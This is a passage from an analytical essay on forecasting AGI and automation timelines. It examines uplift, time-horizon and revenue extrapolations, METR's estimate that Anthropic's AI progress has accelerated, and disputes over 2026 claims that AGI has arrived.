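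It is less convincing about learning speed. The same reader pointed out that people learn most physical skills within ten years, and that thousands of copies of an AI could practice at once, so AI might not need to learn faster than humans. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that this step would be no obstacle if AGI already existed. But if the algorithms arrived in 2038, AI would have only about five years to learn nearly every job, and it couldn't easily learn some of them, such as teaching children to swim, by trial and error. The chance of the second step therefore depends on when the first one happens, which a list of yes-or-no steps doesn't show.

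### The ten steps in late 2026

The software steps look considerably more likely than they did in 2023. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI helps with the research. This faster progress leaves more time before 2043 for AI to learn everything else.

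Whether AI meets the cost limit of $25 an hour now depends on the work. Claude Fable 5 had a budget of $150 for each freelance project in the Remote Labor Index, and the median project takes a person 11.5 hours. That comes to about $13 per hour of human work, well within the limit if the AI succeeds on its first attempt. GPT-6 Astra used $55 of computing to put a pen in a pen holder. If a person needs three seconds for that, the AI costs $66,000 per hour of human work. A single probability for "cost" therefore combines some desk work, where AI already meets the limit, with physical work of this kind, where it far exceeds the limit.

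80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. Restrepo roughly estimates that computing power has to grow between 10,000-fold and 10-million-fold from its 2023 level to match the human workforce. At one doubling every seven months, that would take until somewhere between 2031 and 2037. Such growth would need enormous amounts of electricity, so it may well slow down, but even much slower growth could produce a 10,000-fold increase by 2043.

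The political steps are harder to assess. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Amodei's call shows that fear of AI could cause a delay, one of the dangers on the list. But a three-year pause would make the forecast wrong only if AI would otherwise have arrived in the last three years before the deadline, so faster progress makes this step more likely to hold as well.

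If someone now gave the five technical steps chances of 90%, 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%, and left the other five steps unchanged, the result would be 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote in 2023 that anything above 10% seemed to require unreasonably high probabilities. The five chances above are only illustrative, but none looks unreasonable today.

### The last job in software

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu define full automation of software engineering strictly, as "completely eliminating the need for people with software engineering expertise at tech companies altogether". This definition leads them to a very different conclusion from that of people who expect AI to replace programmers soon, who often point out that AI already writes most of programmers' code.

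They begin with compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into machine code. Compilers write nearly all machine code, yet software engineers still have jobs. In 2000, a web developer needed a lot of custom code to make a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls, but by 2025 a few lines were enough. Employment of software engineers grew over those 25 years.

Erdil and colleagues expect AI to have a similar effect at first, with engineers writing less code and spending more time deciding what a program should do, planning features, testing and coordinating with other teams. When AI can do all of that too, some engineers could become product managers or executives, where their expertise still helps. On this view, companies stop needing such people only when AI can do nearly everything a person does at a computer. Software engineering may therefore be one of the first white-collar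 jobs that AI starts to automate and one of the last that it finishes automating.

Later events fit the first part of this argument. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to. Anthropic adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and it still employs engineers.

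The comparison with compilers is a weaker guide to what happens next. Compilers never became able to plan or test anything, so people did all the new work that compilers made possible, whereas AI is also getting better at the new work. Employment grew for 25 years while automation took over only one layer of the job, which is poor evidence about automation that may keep taking over more layers.

This argument also depends heavily on the strict definition. Suppose that AI plans, writes and tests all of a company's software, but the company's product manager used to be an engineer and makes slightly better decisions as a result. The company still has some use for engineering expertise, so under the strict definition software engineering is not fully automated. The same standard would make almost any profession one of the last to be automated. Law, for example, would not count as fully automated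 as long as a manager who used to be a lawyer negotiated better contracts than other managers.

The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder (AC) is a much easier milestone to reach, since the AI working alone only has to produce as much as the engineers would without AI. Someone who expects AC in 2028 and someone who expects Mechanize's milestone in 2040 may have the same view of the future.

Even if software engineering is the last profession to be fully automated, that doesn't determine the date. If one AI system learned to do nearly everything at a computer, it could take over software engineering, accounting and law at about the same time. "Surprisingly late" might then mean a few months after the other professions. The argument from the definition shows that full automation of software engineering can't come before AI that can do nearly all computer work, but a forecaster needs another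 reason to think such AI is far away.

### From AI research to chips and power

Ajeya Cotra reasons from the order in which she expects AI to take over different sectors. She expects it to take over AI research first, followed by AI production, which includes chips, chip plants and power stations. She expects these two domains to determine how quickly AI takes over all the others.

Writing on Planned Obsolescence in early 2026, Cotra expected AI to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years. It could reach parity within another couple of years, and supremacy within one more. If each step takes the longest she expects, AI would reach supremacy in AI research around 2031. She argues that by parity the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, which would speed up progress enormously.

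The resulting AI would probably need far less data than today's systems to learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and chip making. Cotra thinks automating AI production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to control.

Research would plausibly be automated first, because AI companies know this work best, have strong reasons to automate it, and do most of it on computers. METR's findings have also made the early part of the sequence look more likely. The step from research to production is doubtful because it assumes that progress keeps accelerating, that it produces AI that learns physical work quickly, and that physical constraints don't prevent this.

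Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the first of these as a separate question. He now thinks AI is much closer to automating AI research than he had realized, but he is less sure that progress would then keep speeding up. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and adding AI researchers doesn't add computers. Progress has roughly doubled without running into this limit. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still appear later. Some algorithms may also work only in larger models than anyone can yet train. AI research might then be fully automated by 2031 without producing a very fast learner for many years.

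Fast research also doesn't guarantee that AI will learn physical work quickly. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. An AI can become much better at these without learning to diagnose a fault in a chip plant from three examples. There is some evidence that general progress carries over to physical work. GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model, controlled robot arms twice as well as its predecessor after only two months, though the arms were doing simple jobs on a table.

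Even a very fast learner sometimes has to wait for results. Suppose a factory job takes today's AI a million hours of practice. If a better AI needs only a thousandth of that, 100 robots sharing what they learn could learn it in ten hours. But suppose the AI is trying to reduce the share of a factory's chips that are faulty, and each change takes three months to show its effect. If it needs 20 changes, each based on the result of the last, the work will take five years, even with a million copies of the AI. A better learner might need only four changes and finish in a year.

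Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make a similar point about driverless cars. Traffic simulations are imperfect, so companies had to send out fleets to drive millions of miles and pay people to supervise the cars. Accurate simulations of a chip plant would avoid much of the waiting, and AI researchers far better than today's might be able to build them.

Cotra's order is therefore more convincing than the short interval between research and production. That interval depends on how many slow, real-world trials AI will need, and a doubling in the pace of AI research is only weak evidence of that number. It would be better to test whether each new model needs fewer attempts than the last to learn an unfamiliar physical job.

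### Working backward from early 2027

Readers will have to wait years to find out which of these arguments were right. Greenblatt tried to shorten the wait by taking Anthropic's forecast and asking what should happen before its date. In a March 2025 blog post, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Anthropic often calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

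In November 2025, Greenblatt turned this into three things AI would be able to do. It could advance AI research without human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would. It could do virtually all the remote scientific work at any one company or laboratory in most fields. And it could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though there might not be enough computers to do them all at once. He would count the forecast as wrong if AI obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027.

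Anthropic didn't give a probability. It wrote "we expect" in its blog post, but in its submission to the government it wrote only that such systems "could" emerge by then. Greenblatt assumed Anthropic meant about 50%, while his own estimate was 6%.

He then worked out what an observer should see along the way, starting from *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI reaches roughly this level in September 2027. He judged that the real world of October 2025 resembled the scenario's June 2025. That left 27 months of the scenario to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so he compressed them to about 60% of their length.

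| Date | What should have happened at the leading AI company |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI makes research engineers 1.3x as fast |
| March 2026 | Engineers are 1.8x as fast, and AI completes most tasks that take them a day |
| June 2026 | Engineers are almost 3x as fast, and AI completes most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | Engineers are 5x as fast, and AI completes most tasks that take many months |
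| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists |

Redwood Research chose to measure engineers' speed rather than the share of code that AI writes, because the share is not very informative. In 2025, Anthropic's employees thought AI made them only 20–40% faster, although it probably wrote more than half of the code they kept.

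Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower than in this timeline. He thought engineers would be about 1.75x as fast by December 2026, roughly the speed they reach in March in the timeline.

In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimated that research engineers were already about 1.75x as fast, which was very close to the March milestone and eight months ahead of his own forecast. Anthropic's staff had reported a figure of 4x, but Greenblatt doubted they meant that they were getting as much done as if they worked four times as fast. Surveys like this are weak evidence. METR (2026) found that a similar one in an earlier Anthropic report showed little, partly because its sample was small and partly because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

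By autumn there was evidence about the pace of AI progress itself. To compare it with the milestones, one has to convert it into a speedup of the people doing the work. Greenblatt's April post gives a rough formula:

speedup of AI progress = 2/3 × (speedup of the staff)^0.55 + 1/3

The last third stands for progress from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. The exponent is below 1 because staff also need computers for experiments, so doubling the staff's speed doesn't double the rate at which they improve the algorithms.

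METR's central estimate is that progress has doubled, which implies that staff are about 5.3x as fast. That would put Anthropic at about the September milestone by October. But Lorica notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4x if it includes models from other companies. In Greenblatt's formula, 1.4x means staff are 2.4x as fast, short of the June milestone. The full range implies a staff speedup of anywhere from 1.3x, where the timeline started, to about 12x. METR also attributes only about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which lowers the central estimate of the staff speedup from 5.3x to roughly 4x.

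Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the speedup of researchers higher, at perhaps 10x, partly because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labor. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and the two may agree by coincidence.

A controlled experiment could narrow the range. In a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8x. If Opus 4.6 helped at all, Fable 5's speedup over working without AI must be larger than that, but the pilot covered only one task.

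The December milestone seems to be late, since there is no public sign that AI does virtually all the research engineering at any company. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on November 9 Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met its threshold for doubling the pace of progress, though it was uncertain. A day later the company said it had met the threshold, but based this on the models it expects to build. If AI already did all of Anthropic's engineering, the company would probably have had little doubt that its current model met the threshold.

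So far, the staff's speed has been roughly on the timeline or a few months behind it, while full automation of engineering appears to be further behind. Greenblatt's slower forecast was less accurate about speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that he had expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

This doesn't make powerful AI by March 2027 likely. In 2025, Greenblatt wrote that if the timeline held through June 2026, he would raise his estimate from 6% to only about 15%. He also reasoned that a 50% chance by early 2027 would have to include at least a 25% chance before October 2026. October passed without powerful AI, so even someone who started at 50% should now be at 25 / 75 = 33% at most, before considering any other evidence.

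The milestones are based on smooth progress, so they would be a poor guide if a sudden breakthrough came in January. Even with them, people could still disagree about what counts. The first of Greenblatt's three conditions, AI that advances research about as fast as humans would, is close to what Cotra calls parity, and a company at parity still wants to keep its researchers. In July 2027, people could disagree about whether the AI's solo research proved Anthropic right when its offices were still full of people.

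## Forecasts drawn from a measured trend

Greenblatt started from a date and asked what should happen before it. Forecasters can also start from a trend and work out a date. They choose a measure that changes as AI improves, decide what value it will have when AI meets the definition, and extend the trend to that value.

Suppose the internet provider's support desk needs half as many hours of human work each year as it did the year before. If the provider counts the desk as fully automated once it needs 1% of the original hours, the desk will reach that threshold in 6.6 years. A threshold of 0.1% would take ten years, and the desk would never reach a threshold of zero hours on this trend.

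The AI Futures Project uses this method to forecast Automated Coder (AC), its parity milestone for coding. AC is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose its engineers than its AI. The project's simulation, the AI Futures Model, tracks "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train AI, adjusted for better algorithms. The forecasters use a trend to estimate how much effective compute AC requires, and the simulation then gives a date. They have tried trends in coding uplift, the length of tasks AI can complete, and revenue.

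### Extending the uplift trend

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also describe a much simpler version that uses only three numbers and that anyone can check by hand. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were that AI made coders 2x as fast, that this uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that AC would arrive when uplift reached 20x.

They subtract 1 because an uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference. Going from 1.1x to 1.2x barely changes the uplift, but it doubles what AI adds. The formula is

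months until AC = doubling time × log2((threshold − 1) / (present uplift − 1)).

With Kokotajlo's medians, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log2(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Threshold | Months until AC | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
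| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |

Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x adds less than four months to the forecast, because the increase is less than one doubling. Lowering present uplift from 2x to 1.04x adds almost two years, because it would mean that AI now adds 4% to a coder's output instead of 100%, so the trend starts 25 times lower.

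### Where the inputs come from

The 1.04x figure comes from a METR study that found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought these numbers were too low because participants had to do some tasks without AI, which made people who expected AI to help them a lot less likely to take part. The study was also published in February, six months before the forecast. For both reasons, Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

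Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in April, which is at the other end of the range. Kokotajlo also considered Greenblatt's estimate of 1.7x for AI research as a whole, and settled on 2x for coding.

The doubling time depends even more on the staff surveys. Staff reported an uplift of 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4x for Mythos Preview seven months later. Uplift minus 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Lifland and colleagues estimated when a model on that trend would have reached the same score, which gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo's estimate is five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift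 was growing more slowly.

Lifland and colleagues expect that staff overestimate their uplift, but point out that this distorts the doubling time only if the bias has grown. If staff always report three times what AI really adds, both 0.25 and 3 are three times too high and the ratio between them is unchanged. But the two surveys are not quite comparable, because the first figure is a median from some of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean. If the first figure was accurate and the true figure in April was 2x, uplift minus 1 doubled only twice. After the same correction for Mythos Preview, the doubling time would be just over six months and AC would arrive in late 2028.

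It is also unclear whether people who report their uplift are thinking of coding or of their whole job. Suppose an engineer spends half her time coding and AI makes her coding 20x as fast. She finishes a day's work in 0.5 + 0.5/20 = 52.5% of a day, so she does her whole job only 1.9x as fast. A participant in the discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR noted that if the other half of the job were a strict bottleneck, even unlimited coding speed could at most double the amount of code produced. Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as many lines as they used to, so either much of that code is worth little or AI also speeds up the rest of their work.

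### Why 20x

No one has measured the uplift at which a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI. The median estimate in the full AI Futures Model is 32x. Lifland and colleagues lowered that figure because the model leaves out the possibility that AI does some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

AC is a parity definition, and the uplift at parity depends on how much people and AI gain from working together. In the square-root function used earlier to illustrate the removal test, people and AI reach parity when uplift is only 4x. With a threshold of 4x and Kokotajlo's other medians, AC would arrive in eight months, in April 2027. Choosing between 20x and 32x changes the date much less than lowering the threshold to 4x does, but both figures assume that AI will eventually be able to do every part of the work.

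### One year or 125 years

Before August 2026, the project relied on METR's time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If an AI completes 80% of the software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, its 80% time horizon is three hours.

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland accepted the same definition of AC and used the same forecasting model, but they disagreed about the 80% horizon AC would require. In April 2026, Kokotajlo thought one year would be enough. He had lowered this from three years because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Lifland thought AC required a horizon of 125 years.

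In a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project's April update, Lifland calculated how much this disagreement changed the forecast date for AC. With a present doubling time of 4.5 months and Kokotajlo's other settings, a one-year requirement gave October 2028, and a 125-year requirement gave December 2029, only 14 months later.

The delay is so short because the horizon in the model grows faster than exponentially. Getting from one year to 125 takes almost seven doublings. If each took 4.5 months, the delay would be 31 months, but later doublings take less time. The table shows the effect, starting from the horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. A year in the table is 2,000 working hours, and the rates of acceleration are illustrative.

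| Length of each doubling | One-year horizon | 125-year horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4.5 months | October 2029 | May 2032 | 31 months |
| 6% shorter than the last | January 2029 | March 2030 | 15 months |
| 10% shorter than the last | August 2028 | May 2029 | 9 months |

If the trend accelerates enough, the forecast date hardly changes with which forecaster is right about the requirement. But the date then depends on the acceleration, which is much harder to estimate than the current doubling time. Lifland and colleagues count this among the method's "huge weaknesses", since people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate.

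The trend may also slow down. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its figures in 2026, puts recent growth at about 10x a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. It forecasts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing, because companies will no longer be able to expand reinforcement learning so quickly. If horizons instead doubled every seven months, AI would not reach a one-year horizon until September 2031.

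Lifland gave two main reasons for the gap between one year and 125 years. Kokotajlo thought AC could be less reliable, and he counted the length of large projects differently. If 50 engineers spend 2.5 years on a project, it takes 2.5 calendar years but 125 years of labor. Whether AI needs a horizon of 2.5 or 125 years to take over that project depends on how well it can divide the work among separate agents. Kokotajlo also thought AI might need only a horizon long enough for it to start improving faster than its tasks got longer. Lifland said he did not fully understand this argument.

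### Whether any finite horizon is enough

The AI Futures Project's readers argued about whether the time horizon's growth has to accelerate. Kokotajlo reasoned that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which means an infinite time horizon. A trend that doubles at a constant rate never reaches infinity, so he concluded that growth must at some point be faster than exponential.

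He supported this with a toy model. Suppose AI starts a task with a 10-point lead over a person, who then gains one point an hour. If AI gains nothing, the person catches up after 10 hours. If AI gains 0.9 points an hour, the person needs 100 hours, and if it gains 0.99, the person needs 1,000. Once AI gains a full point an hour, the person never catches up. A small, steady improvement in how well AI keeps working on a problem can therefore make its horizon infinite.

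One reader, a physicist, objected that no finite system can have an infinite horizon and that AC doesn't need one. A software engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career coding does only ten years of it, so an AI with a ten-year horizon could do anything the engineer could. The reader suspected that even a one-month horizon at 80% reliability might be enough. If the horizon kept doubling every 4.5 months, it would reach one month in June 2028 and ten years in January 2031.

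The physicist is right that replacing an engineer doesn't require an infinite time horizon. But AC has to match all the engineers at a company, and 200 engineers can do ten years of one engineer's work in less than three weeks, so ten years isn't an upper limit on the horizon required. Kokotajlo accepted a constant doubling time with a lower requirement as a reasonable view, and the model lets users choose it.

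A more serious objection is that a long horizon may not show that an AI can replace a worker. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* warns that METR's tasks are well-scoped and easy to score, unlike much real work. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* adds that the tasks cover only technical and reasoning work. Most jobs need little planning more than a month ahead, so an AI with a one-month horizon across all remote work would be able to automate much of the economy. Reaching one month on METR's tasks doesn't show that an AI has that broader ability.

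In customer support, for example, a hard case takes an agent 40 minutes, much less than the horizon of today's best models on software. If AI still can't run an internet provider's support desk, the cause must be something other than the length of the cases, such as having no access to the billing system or failing to notice that forty callers live on the same street. A longer horizon on programming tasks would not fix either problem.

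Within software, one AI has different horizons for different kinds of work. Greenblatt estimated for Redwood Research that, compared with METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and a half to a third as long on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. If the gap between METR's tasks and the companies' tasks stays the same size, it delays AC by only one or two doublings. Greenblatt saw no sign that it was growing rapidly. If it did grow, there could be no finite horizon on METR's tasks at which AI could do the company's work and so reach AC. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

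Long horizons are also difficult to measure. To measure a one-year horizon directly, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person a year, and somebody to do them. A 125-year horizon can't be measured this way, because no one could live long enough to finish the tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are already getting harder to measure.

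### Revenue

Revenue is an attractive measure because companies count it carefully. The project's revenue method assumes that the leading AI company's annualized revenue grows exponentially with its ECI score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and in August the score was rising by 15 points a year, which implies tenfold revenue growth a year. The forecasters expected growth to slow, so their median estimates of the current rate were between 5x and 7x a year. They then guessed what the company's revenue would be when AC arrived.

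Suppose the required revenue is 20 times today's. The company would reach it in 20 months if revenue grows 6x a year, in less than 16 months at 10x, and in 33 months at 3x. Overestimating the required revenue by a factor of two adds less than five months to the forecast at 6x a year, so the growth rate again matters more than the threshold.

The growth rate can change for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic, which became a larger part of the total because it grew about 10x a year while OpenAI grew 3–4x. For example, if one company has $30 billion in revenue and triples it every year, while another has $10 billion and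 grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.75x in the first year and 6.7x in the second, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's August update raised other problems with using revenue to measure progress. Competition could keep prices and revenue low even if AI became extremely capable. Revenue could also rise without any gain in capability, because companies were paying for trials or because chip and cloud suppliers were financing their own customers. And an AI company can sell far more of its product without getting closer to AI that needs no human coders. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that revenue is a less direct measure of coding ability than time horizon. Revenue does show that customers find AI useful, which no benchmark can, but customers pay for AI that helps workers as well as AI that replaces them.

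### Three methods with similar answers

The uplift, horizon and revenue methods gave Kokotajlo very similar dates for AC. He had guessed the inputs without calculating the results, so he was struck that the methods had agreed "independently". The agreement made him somewhat more confident.

However, the same person chose the inputs for all three methods, and the same simulation turned them into dates. If that simulation overestimates how quickly effective compute will grow, all three dates are too early. Anthropic's rapid progress also affected all the trends. Lifland and colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs. They concede that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

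Agreement among the three methods is stronger evidence when their errors are less correlated. Suppose each method's date has a typical error of 12 months. If the errors are independent, averaging the three dates reduces the typical error to about 7 months (12 / √3). If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to about 11 months, so the second and third methods add almost nothing.

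Forecasts could also agree by chance because of the thresholds chosen. One forecaster chose a horizon of one year and another chose 125 years, and each choice would have seemed reasonable to the person making it. If two methods had disagreed by a year, a modest change to one of the guessed thresholds could have removed the difference.

Uplift and revenue have not always matched an earlier forecast equally closely. The blog Second Thoughts noted that, by the project's own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of the level forecast for that point in its *AI 2027* scenario, while revenue had reached 80%. Lifland and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in uplift to having since lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's start.

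Kokotajlo also used the *AI 2027* scenario as a fourth check. By August, events seemed to be moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace. The scenario began in spring 2025 and reached AC 21 months later, so at 75% of that pace AC would take 28 months and arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. This check has the advantage of comparing forecasts with events, but the other methods also use many of the same measurements.

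### The August forecasts

The forecasters adjusted the model's results before publishing their own dates for AC.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is earlier than the simple uplift model's May 2028, mainly because progress speeds up in the full model as AI automates research. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for a shortage of training data and for mistakes nobody had found. The project's previous model gave December 2028 for a slightly harder milestone. Lifland had made a similar adjustment to that date, moving it to 2030, and thought his date had held up better. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance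 of AC by January 2030 to 60%.

All these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government intervention to slow it down. Before August, the project's documents implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. An ordinary forecast has to account for them. If Lifland thought there was a 30% chance that regulation would delay AC beyond January 2030, his 50% probability of AC by that date would fall to 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%, and his median would move later.

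The forecasts have also moved a lot in a short time. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model with one that put full automation of coding three to five years later, in large part because it assumed AI would speed up AI research less before then. By April, according to the AI Futures Project, faster progress had brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

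### METR's estimate of faster progress

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled, which contradicted the assumption that had lengthened the December forecasts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the ECI since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone made progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast.

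In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) checked this against their August model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x in November.

They then published forecasts for a harder milestone, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which arrives roughly when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters now expected SAR in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. AI researchers have to write code, so in the project's sequence AC comes no later than SAR. Lifland's median for AC must therefore have moved from January 2030 to 2027 or earlier, a shift of at least two years in under three months.

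They extended several trends to get dates for SAR.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of tasks that Anthropic automates keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Each ECI point keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
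| Only simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7x | February 2027 |

The last date is the least reliable. Lifland and colleagues kept the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate and discarded the rest. This is the correct way to update the forecast if the model was right and something unlikely happened. But the result had a probability of less than 4% under the model, which is also evidence that the model is wrong. If it is, the few futures that match may do so for the wrong reasons. When they also required AI to have sped up progress by 1.2x in May, the dates moved later. They looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

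METR's estimate is uncertain. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that it would not have been surprised if progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, or three times as fast. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4x, when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. However, Lorica notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Cotra finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

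The simple uplift model is very sensitive to this estimate. In August, Lifland and colleagues lengthened the surveys' two-month doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend. If progress has been almost twice as fast since October 2025, Mythos Preview may have been on a new, faster trend, which would make the correction a mistake. With a two-month doubling time and Kokotajlo's other medians, AC arrives in the model around the start of May 2027, a year earlier than in his August calculation.

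These doubling times imply very different levels of uplift by mid-December 2026. Starting from 2x in mid-August, uplift reaches about 2.7x if uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and 5x if it doubles every two. A controlled experiment could tell these figures apart if enough programmers agreed to work without AI for part of it.

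## Disputes over whether the threshold has been reached

In September 2026, two leaders of the AI industry suggested that AGI had arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). On September 6, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

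Neither man specified a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Brockman came closest in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said the real question was whether a system can learn from people and adapt to what they need. He expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross "most people's AGI threshold". That is a prediction about how people will use a word, which a survey could check, not a claim that AI has replaced anyone. In the same interview, Brockman said that human oversight must last forever and that software engineers were working harder than ever.

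Huang had already declared the arrival of AGI once in 2026. TechSpot (2026) reports that he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw the first time and Astra the second. AGI cannot arrive twice, so he either changed his definition or was wrong at least once. His company, Nvidia, also sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that investors didn't care about his announcement, which suggests that they found nothing useful in the term.

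Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. That standard is very strict, because AI could take over every paid job and still fail it on a single trivial task.

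### Published definitions

The AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game to Nilsson's employment test. It concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Astra's results were relevant to several of the proposed abilities, but nobody had directly evaluated it on others. For the imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

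The available scores gave very different impressions. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, but only 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

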